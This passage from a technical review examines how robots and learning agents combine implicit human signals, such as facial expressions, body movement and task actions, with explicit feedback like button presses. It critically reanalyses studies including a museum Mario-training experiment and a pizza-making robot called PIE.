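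If only one of the five grips is right and the user presses once for each wrong one, a program that ruled out each rejected grip would need at most four presses per episode, or 60 in all. The face-valuing agent needed more than twice that many, and the comparison agent, at 623.6, more than ten times. Both agents must have repeated mistakes that the user had already corrected, or received presses for other reasons, such as acting too slowly. Keeping track of rejected grips might therefore have saved more presses than the camera did.

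The comparison agent was also at a disadvantage with familiar objects. For each action, it estimated a value by adding one learned number for the grip, one for the object, and a constant. With two grips and two objects, where each grip matches one object, stepping forward should be worth 0 for each matching pair and −5 for each mismatch, so the matches should total 0 and the mismatches −10. But the agent's estimates for the two totals are always equal, because they add up the same numbers. The agent could still learn which grip to choose for each object, but it could not accurately estimate when it was safe to step forward. A separate entry for every combination of grip and object would have removed this problem.

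*Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing* (Alonso, 2019) used a similar task with two object sizes and four grips, but replaced the face with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down detected by a hand-tracking device. The user could also press the space bar to give a negative reward. The agent with gestures needed about half as many presses as an agent that observed only its current grip. It needed about as many as an agent that observed both the grip and the object's size, but the agent that observed size finished in fewer steps on average.

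In this test, the extra signal saved presses only when the other agent lacked basic information about the task. Alonso points out that a real prosthesis would not know the object's size, so the user's gesture could make up for a missing sensor. A camera pointed at the object might also provide the size, without any effort from the user. The experiment was small, with three runs of 15 episodes per agent, and Alonso calls for tests with more users.

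### Signalling with the face

All the data in the 2016 study came from one well-trained user. Veeriah and colleagues asked this person to be as expressive as possible and to show pleasure or displeasure with simple, repeatable expressions that the program could tell apart. Those expressions were therefore explicit feedback, so the experiment mostly tested whether deliberate facial signals can replace button presses, and it provides little evidence about spontaneous reactions.

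It also makes the saving in effort hard to measure. In the second experiment the user pressed the button about 486 fewer times, but had to watch the agent try out grips and produce an approving expression at the right moment in every episode. They probably had to hold the expression too, since the agent chose each of its ten forward steps based on the user's face at that moment. Nobody counted the expressions or asked how tiring they were. A facial signal may be much easier than a press for someone whose hands are busy or who has lost a hand, even if it takes just as much attention, but it may not be easier for someone sitting at a keyboard.

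The user was not told which agent was running, which should have kept them from favouring one. But an agent that waits for a smile behaves quite differently from one that ignores the face, so an experienced user may well have guessed which it was.

Veeriah Jeya Veeraiah later tested a modified version with five people who had never used the system. In this version, a "critic" learns to score each expression by the future reward it signals, and an "actor" chooses actions using only that score. Separating the two should make it possible to reuse the critic in another task, where the same person's smile would presumably mean the same thing, but the experiments covered only the grip task. The actor is limited because a single score can indicate whether to continue but not which of several alternatives to choose.

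With a new object in every episode, the five newcomers completed 15 episodes in fewer time steps with the face-valuing agent than with the comparison agent (p = 0.02). An experienced user got a similar result (p = 0.005), which suggests that the method doesn't depend on a highly practised user. But the time steps don't show whether the newcomers pressed the button less, and the comparison agent still could not carry anything over to new objects.

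The thesis assumes that users will react visibly to the agent and cites research on drivers as support. In one study, recordings of drivers' faces predicted their satisfaction with a voice-controlled navigation system better than their speech did. This makes spontaneous facial feedback plausible, but a driver struggling with a navigation system has more reason to grimace than someone watching a simulated gripper.

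No later study appears to have repeated the press count with untrained users who were given no instructions about their faces. Few could have, since *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes combining explicit and implicit feedback as still relatively rare.

### When the face and the button disagree

If the user smiles and presses the button at the same time, the agent has to return to the station, whatever it has learned about smiles. The −5 also lowers its estimate for stepping forward when it sees that kind of smile. So if someone often smiles in amusement at bad grips and then presses the button, the agent will gradually stop treating that smile as approval.

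This correction depends on the user continuing to press the button. When the user doesn't press, TAMER leaves its model unchanged, but here the agent receives a reward of 0, the highest it can get. If a tired user lets the agent approach with the wrong grip, the estimated value of stepping forward at a blank or unhappy face rises back towards 0. The agent then becomes less cautious about faces that used to predict a press.

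The user also can't signal approval with the button, which is a problem when the grip is right but they are frowning in concentration. The agent may keep changing grips because it has learned that stepping forward at a frown leads to a press. Pressing the button would make things worse, so the user has to change their expression or wait for the agent to step forward by chance.

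## What faces add to key presses and survey answers

The main user in the face-valuing experiments had practised making clear expressions. Two later studies by different teams filmed hundreds of ordinary people who also gave explicit feedback. In the first, reported in 2020, museum visitors trained a game character with key presses. In the second, reported in 2023, people played alongside a computer-controlled teammate and then rated it in a survey.

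The museum study measured how well a face predicts a key press. This doesn't show how much the face adds, because even a decoder that predicted every press perfectly would only give the robot information it already had from the presses. To measure what the face adds, researchers need to predict a separate outcome, such as which of two behaviours the person prefers, and compare predictions made with and without the face, as the 2023 study did.

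### Training Mario in a museum

The 2020 experiment, described in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, took place at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam. 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained a TAMER agent to play Infinite Mario, a version of Super Mario Bros, and the researchers kept the data from 498 of them. Trainers had up to 15 minutes and gave feedback with two keys, one worth +1 and the other −1. Families and groups of friends took part together, up to four people at a time, at separate tables facing away from each other. A camera on each screen filmed the trainer's face.

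The researchers randomly assigned visitors to four conditions. The control group trained with the keys. In the "expression" condition, the researchers also told trainers that happy and sad faces would count as positive and negative reward. In fact, every agent learned only from the keys, because interpreting faces live in a busy museum was too difficult. In the "competition" condition, trainers saw a leaderboard with the names, scores and ranks of the others in their group. The "combined" condition had both the instruction and the leaderboard. The control and competition groups provide better evidence about spontaneous reactions because they were not told that their faces would count.

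The decoder was a neural network that predicted which key a person had pressed from video of the second before and the second after the press. The researchers always tested it on people who were not in its training data. The recordings contained about 207,000 presses, of which 52% were positive. That share was much smaller than in Candon's Space Invaders sessions with the humanoid robot, probably because Mario started with no knowledge of the game and so got more criticism.

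| Condition | Trainers | Accuracy on positive presses | Accuracy on negative presses | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 109 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Expression | 100 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Competition | 135 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Combined | 154 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The decoder clearly did better than random guessing, which scored 0.50 or 0.51, but that baseline is a little too easy to beat. In the expression and combined groups, one of the keys accounted for about 58% of the presses, so always guessing that key would have scored 0.58. Averaging the accuracies for positive and negative presses corrects for this imbalance and gives scores of about 0.66, 0.69, 0.73 and 0.77 for the four conditions. By this measure, competition added seven or eight percentage points and the instruction added about four.

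The researchers also tracked 512 points on each face to measure its movement around the time of a key press. The instruction mainly increased movement around the mouth, while competition increased it across almost the whole face. This is encouraging for using spontaneous reactions, because people who cared about the result showed more on their faces without anyone asking them to.

A leaderboard may also change what people react to. Someone who sees Mario die may press the negative key and grimace because their sister is now in the lead. The grimace then predicts the key press correctly, but it would mislead a robot that treated every grimace as a judgement of its latest action. People rarely compete with their families over how well a household robot performs, so the control group's 0.66 is the best guide to ordinary use. Even 0.66 may be too high, because the people in the control group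 were concentrating on training the agent.

### From accuracy to reliability

The control group's accuracy is close to the 0.65 assumed for the face decoder in the pizza example. But it measures agreement with the key press, and people sometimes press the wrong key. Suppose, as before, that a press matches the person's judgement 90% of the time, and that the decoder's errors are independent of the person's. A decoder with reliability q then agrees with the press with probability

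0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)

Setting this equal to 0.66 gives a reliability of 0.70, so one reaction adds or subtracts 0.85 in log-odds, compared with 2.20 for a key press. The same calculation for the combined group gives a reliability of 0.85, or 1.73 in log-odds. A reaction from someone who is competing and trying to be expressive therefore shifts the log-odds about twice as much as one from the control group.

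These estimates apply only to moments when someone pressed a key. People probably press when they have a clear opinion, and the press sets which two seconds of video the decoder examines. A robot in a kitchen would have to find the reactions itself. The researchers leave open whether faces help when nobody presses anything, as in Candon's pizza story.

The study also gives no sign that people press keys less when they think the agent can read their faces. Trainers who got the instruction pressed about as often as those who did not, and in all four conditions feedback increased at first and then fell sharply. But the researchers had told trainers to make the expressions along with their key presses, so the trainers had little reason to press less.

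### Replacing presses with predictions

To test whether an agent could learn from the decoded faces, the researchers trained new agents on the recorded sequences of situations and actions, changing only the feedback. Some agents received the original feedback, some received the decoder's predictions, and some received random feedback. A fourth group received the original feedback reduced to "positive" or "negative", which is what a perfect decoder of this type would produce. The researchers tested each agent over 20 games after every 200 training steps.

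With recordings from the control, expression and competition groups, agents trained on predictions did only slightly better than agents trained on random feedback. With the combined group's recordings, agents trained on predictions scored about 10 points, and agents trained with the perfect decoder scored about 20. Both scores are low, since finishing a level earns 100 points. An agent that one of the researchers trained in person reached 120 points after 12 attempts at the easiest level. A decoder can therefore be well above chance and still be almost useless as the only source of feedback.

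Even a perfect decoder that predicted only whether feedback was positive or negative would have lost useful information. In every condition, the agents' scores rose early in training and then fell. The researchers had noticed that many trainers, once Mario could run to the right, began teaching him extra behaviors, such as collecting mushrooms. These earned no points, and Mario had to stop running to learn them. Agents trained on the original feedback later recovered, but those trained on plain positives and negatives did not. The original feedback added up key presses that came close together, so it reflected how strongly the trainer felt. The researchers suggest that a decoder should predict the strength of feedback as well as whether it is positive or negative.

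This simulation tests substitution, the use of faces in place of presses. It does not test live fusion, because in it no agent learned from both signals or while the person was watching. The trainers were recorded reacting to an agent that learned from their presses, so the recordings can't show how they would have reacted to one that misread their faces. They might have frowned harder, helping the agent correct itself, or given up. The substitution was also incomplete, because the simulation still needed the presses to select the video clips.

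### Adding faces to survey answers

Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*, tested whether faces add information to what people report. They recruited 360 people online to play two games of Space Invaders with a computer-controlled teammate while a webcam filmed them. In one game, the teammate crossed to the player's side twice to help while enemies remained on its own side. In the other, it helped only after clearing its own side. The researchers didn't ask players to be expressive or tell them whether to see the teammate as a partner or a rival.

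After each game, players answered questions about the teammate, including how much they liked its behaviour and how annoying it was. At the end they said which of the two behaviours they preferred. The survey answers are the explicit signal here, although players gave them to inform the researchers, not to teach the teammate.

The final data covered 194 people, of whom 60% preferred late help, 26% preferred early help and 14% had no preference. The researchers excluded the other 166 participants, who withdrew, had a poor connection or had too little usable webcam footage. A robot that relies on faces may have similar gaps in its data.

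The researchers trained models to predict each person's preference, first from the survey answers alone and then from those answers plus measurements of the face and head. For each game, software produced 59 numbers describing how much the person's gaze and head moved and the strength of 17 facial movements, such as raising the outer eyebrows.

They scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall. For the answer "late help", precision is the share of people with that predicted answer who really gave it, and recall is the share of people who gave it that the model identified. F1 is then

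2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers averaged the F1 scores for the three possible answers, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. A model that always predicts "late help" is right 60% of the time and has an F1 of 0.75 for that answer (precision 0.60, recall 1). But it scores 0 for the other two answers, so its average is 0.25. Guessing at random, with each answer chosen as often as it occurs in the data, scores about 0.33.

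The table shows the best F1 score for each type of model. The last column gives scores for models that also use records of what happened in the game, personal details such as age and gaming habits, or both.

| Type of model | Survey | Survey and face | Survey, face and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Neural network | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
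| Nearest neighbours | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

Adding faces improved three of the four types of model. The exception was nearest neighbours, which bases its prediction on the most similar people in the data, so unusual cases and irrelevant measurements can easily distort it. The gains were small. If the number of correct predictions rose in line with F1, the other models classified about 6 to 12 more people correctly out of 194 when faces were added.

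In a random forest that used all the features, the three most important were still survey answers about how much the player liked the teammate's behaviour, how annoying they found it and how competent they thought it was. The next two were combinations of facial measurements. They mostly reflected blinking in the late-help game, and raised outer eyebrows, lowered lip corners and stretched lips in the early-help game. Blinking is hard to interpret as a judgement of the teammate and may have more to do with the effort of following a fast game.

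The survey answers alone scored only about 0.50, which left room for another signal to help. The low score is perhaps surprising, since players had said after each game how much they liked the teammate's behaviour. One difficulty is that only 28 people had no preference, so the models had few examples of that answer. People may also judge two games differently when they compare them directly than when they rate each one separately.

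The highest score, 0.60, came from a support vector machine that also had the game records. But the researchers did not test survey answers and game records without faces, so we can't tell whether the faces contributed to that score. They also did not test faces alone, which would have shown whether a camera could replace the survey. Adding the personal details to the game records lowered the support vector machine's score, so more information did not always help.

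### The best of eighty versions

Each score in the table is the best of several versions, and there were many more versions with faces than without. The survey had four versions, because Candon and colleagues could use all the answers or a selection, and could enter the two games separately or as a difference. The face data had 20, from four ways of summarising the games and five levels of data compression, including none. Combining these with the four survey versions gives 80 versions that use both.

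The best of 80 versions will usually score higher than the best of four, even if faces contain no useful information. Suppose all the versions are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the versions were independent, the best of four would score about 0.02 too high on average, and the best of 80 about 0.05 too high. The difference of 0.03 is as large as the gain from adding faces to the random forest or the neural network.

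The real advantage is probably smaller, because the versions used the same people and much of the same information, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. But the researchers also tuned each type of model using survey answers alone and kept those settings when they added faces, which favours the survey-only versions. A small real gain is plausible, especially for the support vector machine, but its size is uncertain.

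The researchers tested each version by leaving out one person at a time, training on the other 193 and predicting that person's preference. They then reported the version that did best across all 194 predictions. They could have avoided inflating the result by choosing the version separately for each prediction, using only the 193 people in the training data.

### A similar gain from body movement

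A more recent experiment also found a modest benefit from decoding people's reactions, though from body movement instead of faces. In *PARSNiP* (Zhou, Vroon and colleagues, 2025), 30 people walked along a marked path while an operator made a wheeled robot do things like block their way or suddenly speed up. The participants then watched the recordings in two-second clips. For each clip they rated how appropriate the robot's behaviour was, and reported their own emotion and attention.

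Models predicted the appropriateness ratings with 63% accuracy from the movements of the person and the robot. Adding an algorithm's estimates of emotion and attention raised this to 68%. Replacing those estimates with people's own reports raised it to 79%.

This suggests that knowing how someone feels is useful and that the decoder recovered only about a third of the benefit. But the 79% probably exaggerates what a perfect decoder could achieve. People reported their emotions and rated the robot in the same questionnaire, so someone who had just called a moment unpleasant may have been more inclined to call the robot's behaviour inappropriate. Emotion and attention were themselves estimated from movement, so the increase to 68% may have come from the models making better use of data they already had rather than from new information.

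### Reactions and ratings over a whole session

To study fusion properly, researchers need recordings in which people both react to a robot and judge it throughout the same session. *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) provides two such datasets. REACT-Nao contains about 864 minutes from 72 people in the Space Invaders sessions with the humanoid robot, including their key presses, a record of the game and images of their faces. REACT-Shutter contains about 160 minutes from 40 people whom a small robot photographed. It includes facial measurements, the robot's actions and people's ratings of those actions, but no raw images.

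The REACT-Nao data has few examples of disapproval. A typical person would give about eight negative presses in the whole session, based on around four presses a minute for 12 minutes, with 16.5% of them negative. The museum recordings, by comparison, contain almost 100,000 negative presses in total. A decoder trained on REACT-Nao could look accurate by predicting approval nearly every time, so researchers should report its accuracy on negative presses separately.

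Candon and colleagues used the datasets to examine how reactions change over a session. They added up the strength of all facial movements as a rough measure of expressiveness. In REACT-Nao, people were more expressive when the robot's spaceship visited their side of the screen in the third and fourth games than when it visited in the fifth and sixth. They were also more expressive during the first visit of the third game than during the last visit of the fourth.

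The drop after the fourth game has other possible explanations. The robot changed its strategy at that point, from three visits per game to a single visit after it had cleared its own side. It also reminded people to give feedback in the third and fourth games, but not in later ones. The decline between the third and fourth games is better evidence that people got used to the robot, because its strategy was the same in both.

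In REACT-Shutter, the robot took six photographs, each after four actions such as telling a joke or changing its pose. People became slightly less expressive over the 24 actions, but tended to become more expressive during the four actions before each photograph. The overall decline was statistically significant, but the correlation was weak, so expressiveness must also depend on many other things.

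If reactions fade, a decoder that reads every expression the same way may mistake a familiar user's slight frown for indifference. It could instead compare each reaction with that person's recent behaviour. Fading also makes faces less likely to make up for missing key presses. In the Space Invaders sessions, facial reactions to the robot's visits weakened even though people kept pressing the keys at much the same rate. But the expressiveness measure only captures how much faces moved, and a small movement may still be informative.

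Later studies have mostly added new recordings instead of testing fusion on these. *RFM-HRI* (2026) lists REACT as related work alongside two newer datasets, REFLEX and HRI-SENSE. REFLEX records people's reactions to robot failures and to different explanations of those failures over repeated interactions. HRI-SENSE combines people's behaviour during a shared task with questionnaires about frustration and satisfaction. *RFM-HRI* also adds its own data on failures by a medical robot that fetches items.

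No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used REACT to measure how much faces improve on key presses. In a 2026 dissertation, Candon notes that the webcam study reduced faces to summary statistics and suggests the timing of expressions could provide a much stronger signal.

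## Buttons and task actions in a pizza-making robot

After the webcam study, Candon's group turned to a different kind of implicit feedback, namely what a person does with the ingredients while cooking with a robot. In March 2026 they presented PIE (Preference learning from Implicit and Explicit feedback), a system that combines these task actions with presses of a "good job" or "bad job" button. Candon had told AIhub in July 2025 that the first version would leave out faces because they are so hard to interpret.

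In simulations, the combination clearly did better than either signal alone. With 21 people, the differences were smaller and less certain, and most of the benefit seems to have come from the actions.

### One set of preferences for two cooks

The robot fetches ingredients from a storage area and places them on a shared workstation. The person adds each one to the pizza or returns it. Both have the pizza's ingredient list, but only the person knows how they like to work. Candon and colleagues describe these preferences with eight features. Six concern the order of ingredients, such as cheese before sauce, and two concern how many ingredients may be on the workstation at once.

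Each partner has a reward function with two parts:

R_robot = G_robot + γ w·φ_robot

R_person = G_person + γ w·φ_person

G is the goal reward, which is highest when a needed ingredient moves to the workstation or onto the pizza. φ lists an action's scores on the eight features, and w lists the features' weights. w·φ is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by its weight. γ sets how much preferences matter compared with finishing the pizza. For the robot, w is the only unknown in these equations.

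The same w appears in both equations, so the robot can learn how to do its own job by watching the person do theirs. The robot can't add cheese to the pizza and the person doesn't fetch it from storage, but either of them can handle cheese before sauce. If the person consistently adds cheese first, the robot infers that it should bring cheese first.

The goal reward helps the robot avoid inferring a preference from an action that the task already explains. For example, someone who puts pepperoni on a pepperoni pizza is following the recipe.

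### Accepted and rejected actions

PIE's representation of feedback comes from an earlier system for robots that ask a teacher questions (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023, *INQUIRE*). Each piece of feedback divides the actions available at that moment into an accepted set and a rejected set.

| What the person does | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Presses "good job" | The robot's action | The robot's other options |
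| Presses "bad job" | The robot's other options | The robot's action |
| Takes an action in the task | That action | The person's other options |

INQUIRE treats a demonstration the same way PIE treats a task action, except that a demonstration shows what the robot should do. INQUIRE also chooses which kind of question to ask by weighing the expected information against the effort required of the teacher. Fitzgerald and colleagues set that effort at 20 for a demonstration and 5 for a "good" or "bad" label. They tested the system only with simulated teachers, so these values are assumptions. If they are roughly right, task actions are especially useful, because they give the robot the same form of information as the most demanding kind of feedback, and the person was going to make the pizza anyway.

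Praise is more specific than criticism in this scheme. If the robot could have passed any of five ingredients, "good job" picks out one of them, while "bad job" only means that at least one of the other four would have been better.

Praise can also be too specific. Suppose the person doesn't care whether olives or mushrooms come first. If they praise the robot for passing the olives, PIE counts the mushrooms as rejected, and if one of the features covers that order, the robot begins to infer a preference that doesn't exist. These errors may cancel out over many pizzas, because the robot will sometimes be praised for passing the mushrooms first. But they won't cancel out if the person always adds olives first out of habit, perhaps because the container is closer, and that person will seem to care about the order.

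To learn w, PIE looks for the weights that make all the feedback so far most likely:

L(w) = product over all feedback of [ Σ B(a) over accepted actions / Σ B(a) over accepted and rejected actions ]

B(a) = exp(β · R(a))

For a button press, R is the robot's reward function and β is β_exp, the rationality parameter for explicit feedback. For a task action, R is the person's reward function and β is β_imp, the rationality parameter for implicit feedback. PIE multiplies the likelihoods of the two signals, as described earlier, with the person's actions as the second signal. INQUIRE used a single β of 20 for every type of feedback, but PIE's separate parameters can allow for someone who presses the buttons carefully and cooks carelessly, or the reverse.

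### A worked update

Suppose cheese and sauce are both on the workstation and the person adds the cheese. To keep the example small, assume that these are the only two options, that γ is 1, and that only one feature matters. It scores 1 for putting cheese first and 0 for putting sauce first, and its weight is w. The pizza needs both ingredients, so the goal rewards are equal and cancel out. The probability of what the person did is then

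P(cheese first | w) = exp(β_imp · w) / (exp(β_imp · w) + 1)

With β_imp = 1, this probability is 0.73 if the person prefers cheese first (w = 1) and 0.27 if they prefer sauce first (w = −1). If the robot started with equal probabilities for the two preferences, the probability that the person prefers cheese first is now 0.73.

On the next pizza, the robot passes the sauce first and the person presses "bad job". The sauce goes into the rejected set and the cheese into the accepted set. If β_exp is 2, the probability of this press is 0.88 for w = 1 and 0.12 for w = −1. Multiplying the evidence from the action and the press gives 0.64 for cheese first and 0.03 for sauce first, which rescales to a 0.95 probability of cheese first. The robot used both the action, which was about what to put on the pizza, and the press, which was about what to pass, to update its estimate of the same weight.

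PIE doesn't restrict itself to two possible values. It keeps a collection of candidate weight lists, which are random at the start. After each new piece of feedback, it adjusts every candidate in the direction that makes the accumulated feedback more likely, and it uses the average of the candidates as its estimate. In the example, the adjustment after the person adds the cheese is proportional to

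β_imp · (1 − P(cheese first | w))

This value is 0.5 for a candidate with w = 0 but only 0.27 for one with w = 1, because the second candidate already made the action fairly likely. A candidate therefore changes little in response to feedback that it predicts well.

The calculation keeps all feedback and gives an action from the first pizza as much weight as one from the last. This makes sense if preferences are stable, but the robot would be slow to adapt if someone changed their mind. A pizza with five ingredients requires at least five additions from the person, who may press a button only once or twice, so the actions will dominate the estimate unless β_exp is much higher than β_imp.

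### Simulated cooks

Candon and colleagues first ran 100 simulated interactions of 10 pizzas each. Every simulated person had randomly chosen preferences, chose actions according to the formula that PIE assumes, and pressed a button after every robot action. They pressed "good job" if no other action would have earned the robot more reward, and "bad job" otherwise. The robot followed only the recipe, so that its behaviour didn't change as the estimates improved.

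The researchers measured error as the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true weights. After 10 pizzas, the average error was 0.15 with both signals, 0.25 with buttons only and 0.24 with actions only. The advantage of the combination was statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

The nearly equal results for buttons and actions are misleading because they average over three settings of the rationality parameter. In each setting, the researchers used the same value (0.1, 1 or 10) for the person's actual behaviour and for both of the robot's assumptions. But the simulated button presses were always correct, so at 0.1 the robot treated perfect feedback as almost random. Its error from buttons alone was then 0.44, the worst result in the experiment.

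Judging from the published averages, the error in the other two settings, with values of 1 and 10, averaged roughly 0.16 for buttons alone and 0.22 for actions alone. With both signals, it was 0.08 and 0.09 in the two settings. Correct presses after every step were therefore more informative than actions, but adding the actions still cut the error by almost half.

A second simulation tested what happens when the robot is wrong about how rationally the person acts. The person's true rationality value was 1 or 10, and the robot assumed either the correct value or the other one. Wrong assumptions increased the error (p < 0.0001), especially when the true value was 1 and the robot assumed 10. This fits Ghosal and colleagues' finding that overestimating rationality does more harm than underestimating it.

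In the cheese example, a person with a β of 1 who prefers cheese first will still add the sauce first about 27% of the time. Each mistake lowers the robot's estimated odds of the true preference over its opposite by a factor of 2.7 if the robot assumes the correct β, and by a factor of about 22,000 if it assumes a β of 10.

Wrong assumptions about the buttons mattered less. The simulated presses contained no mistakes, yet the error rose only from 0.10 when the robot assumed a β_exp of 10 to 0.12 when it assumed 1. The error was highest when the robot was wrong about both signals. Real people do press the wrong button, so setting β_exp too high could do much more harm than this simulation suggests.

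These results are close to a best case. The simulated people acted according to the robot's own model, and the same weights determined both their actions and their button presses. They also pressed the buttons far more often than real people do, which probably overstates how useful the buttons are. If people pressed them only occasionally, their actions might contribute a larger share of the information.

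### Twenty-one real cooks

For the real test, 21 people each made three pizzas with a robot arm that passed them ingredients in plastic containers. A second, tabletop robot talked to them and occasionally reminded them to give feedback. They could press two illuminated buttons on the table, one for "good job" and one for "bad job".

Each participant first made a simple practice pizza following a basic preference. They then chose a preference from a set and talked through hypothetical situations with the experimenter to make sure they understood it. Because the researchers knew which preference each person had chosen, they could check the robot's estimates against it. But participants were following a rule they had just rehearsed, so their actions may have been more consistent than they would be at home.

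The robot learned afterwards, from the recorded data. For each person, the researchers fitted β_imp and β_exp to the practice pizza and then used those values for the other three. This kind of calibration had helped in the experiments by Ghosal and colleagues, but one simple pizza provides few actions and perhaps even fewer presses, and people were still getting used to the buttons. A poor estimate of either β would affect everything the robot learned from that person.

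| Feedback used | Error, simulation | Error, 21 people | Share of wrong robot actions, 21 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 0.25 | 1.005 | 0.466 |
| Actions only | 0.24 | 0.911 | 0.333 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.849 | 0.364 |

The errors with real people were about four to six times as large as in the simulation. This is partly because the robot had data from three pizzas instead of ten, but real feedback was probably also sparser and less consistent.

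The combination had the lowest average error, but the overall difference between the three methods was not statistically significant (F(2,40) = 2.77, p = 0.07). Buttons alone did worse than the average of the three methods (p = 0.037). Candon and colleagues did not compare the methods in pairs, and they advise caution about the results.

The study's published statistics allow a rough comparison, implying a standard error of about 0.067 for the difference between any two methods. The gap between buttons alone and the combination is 0.156, or 2.3 standard errors, which would be of borderline significance after correcting for three comparisons. The gap between actions alone and the combination is 0.062, less than one standard error. The study therefore provides some evidence that adding actions to buttons helps, but very little that adding buttons to actions does.

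### What "conflict percentage" measures

The last column of the table gives the share of robot actions that would have been wrong. To calculate it, the researchers simulated a robot that made a whole pizza using the estimated weights, and counted how often its action differed from the best one under the person's true weights. The share was 0.333 with actions alone and 0.364 with both signals. Adding the buttons did not improve the robot's behaviour on this measure, although the difference is small enough to be chance. Buttons alone led to the wrong action almost half the time.

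Candon and colleagues call this measure the "conflict percentage". The conflict is between the robot's behaviour and the person's preferences, not between the buttons and the actions. A robot could have a high conflict percentage even if the two signals never disagreed, because both might be misleading in the same way. The study doesn't report how often someone pressed "good job" and then did something that implied the opposite.

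A lower error in the weights doesn't always mean fewer wrong actions. Suppose the true weight for cheese before sauce is 0.9 and the estimate is 0.3. The error is 0.6, but if nothing else distinguishes the two actions, the robot still brings the cheese first. If the true weight is 0.1 and the estimate is −0.1, the error is only 0.2, but the robot wrongly brings the sauce first. The person making the pizza sees the robot's actions but not the weights, so the combination's slightly lower error helps them only if it also changes what the robot does.

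### Do people want the robot to do as they do?

PIE depends on the assumption that one set of weights governs both partners' actions. This was true by design in the simulation. In the study with real people, the best support for the assumption is that the robot could have chosen correctly about two-thirds of the time, in a job the people never did themselves, by watching only what they did with the ingredients. But participants had chosen their preferences from a set that the researchers designed to apply to both partners, so the study could hardly have shown the assumption to be false.

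Outside the laboratory, some preferences don't transfer from a person to a robot. Candon told AIhub that she loves to cook, so she would want a robot to do little more than wash the dishes. A robot that watched her would see her always choose cooking over washing up, and if it applied the same preference to itself, it would do the cooking and leave her the dishes. PIE avoids this problem by fixing each partner's role in advance, so it can't learn how a person wants to divide the work.

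Even when roles are fixed, the person and the robot may need to follow different orders. Someone who adds cheese before sauce may want the robot to put the sauce out first, at the back of the workstation, so that the cheese ends up within reach. People also plan ahead, but PIE assumes they choose whichever action is best at that moment. If someone adds the olives early only to clear space for a large container, the robot may conclude that they prefer adding olives early.

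The robot's behaviour can also distort the evidence. If it brings the sauce first, a polite or impatient person may use the sauce right away, even though they would rather have waited for the cheese. The goal reward explains part of that choice, since the pizza needs sauce. But if the robot gives the goal too little weight, it will mistake this compliance for a preference for the order it chose. Pressing "bad job" could correct the mistake, which is a good reason to keep the buttons even if they add little on average.

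To test the assumption, one could estimate separate sets of weights from each person's actions and from their button presses. If the two sets differed by more than chance would explain, the robot could stop sharing weights for that person, or share only those that agreed. The test would need many more presses per person than three pizzas are likely to produce.

### Whether PIE saves effort

Candon and colleagues hope that robots like this will need less teaching, but their study measured what the program could learn from recordings, not how hard people worked. Every participant made three pizzas, regardless of which signals the program later used. The robot did not adapt during the session, so participants never saw it improve and had no chance to stop pressing the buttons once it had learned enough.

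The reminders also make the number of presses hard to interpret. Candon's dissertation compares the same ten seconds of the Space Invaders game for people who had just heard a reminder and people who had not. Those who had heard one pressed about 22 times a minute, compared with about 7 for the others. The study counted the presses without assessing their quality, so the additional ones may have been less informative. In the pizza study, reminders probably made buttons alone look better than they would have without reminders. They also interrupted the cooking, which burdens people even if they press nothing.

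A robot that adapted during the task might get less information from people's actions than the recordings suggest. The robot in the study followed only the recipe, so it often brought ingredients in an order the person didn't want, which gave them opportunities to show what they preferred. A robot that had partly learned the order would bring the expected ingredient, and the person would use it. If that ingredient was the only one on the workstation, the person could only add it or return it, which would give the robot little information about the order of the rest.

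To find out whether PIE saves effort, researchers would have to let the robot adapt during the session, leave out the reminders, and compare how many button presses and how much time people need before the robot works equally well with each method. They should also test a version without buttons. If actions alone do almost as well as the combination, as the results from these 21 people suggest, asking for a button press only when the person's actions are ambiguous might save the most effort.

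## Facial expressions and brain signals added to task rewards or gestures

The pizza robot learned one person's preferences, so both of its signals came from that person. Other robots already receive a reward for completing their task, but the reward is sparse, meaning they rarely get it. A robot in a maze may earn points only at the exit, which it may almost never reach by moving at random. Researchers have therefore added decoded reactions as feedback on individual steps.

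Researchers often claim that adding facial expressions or brain signals helps a robot learn faster than it would from the sparse task reward alone, and that people have to do less explicit teaching. They can test the first claim by comparing the robot with one that gets no human feedback, but to test the second they have to compare it with a robot that people teach with buttons, demonstrations or corrections. Most of the evidence is about the first claim.

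### Separate estimates for the task and the person

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, combined TAMER, which predicts the person's feedback H(s, a), with deep Q-learning (DQN), which trains a neural network to estimate the total task reward Q(s, a). DQN-TAMER learns the two estimates separately and combines them only when it chooses an action:

action = the a that maximises α_q · Q(s, a) + α_h · H(s, a)

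Both weights start at 1. The program multiplies α_h, the weight on human feedback, by 0.9999 after every step, so it halves about every 6,900 steps. The robot therefore follows the person early on and relies on the task reward later.

As in policy shaping, human feedback is never added to the task reward. But the fading weight limits what the robot can learn from people. Suppose Q is 0.6 for passing the cheese and 0.5 for passing the pepperoni, and the robot has learned from frowns to expect feedback of −0.4 for the cheese and +0.2 for the pepperoni. At first the totals are 0.2 and 0.7, so the robot passes the pepperoni. After 20,000 steps α_h is 0.14, the totals are 0.55 and 0.53, and the robot passes the cheese again. This is good if the decoder misread the frowns, but if the person really wanted the pepperoni first, the robot has stopped acting on their preference. Like potential-based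 shaping, the method suits tasks where the reward is already complete.

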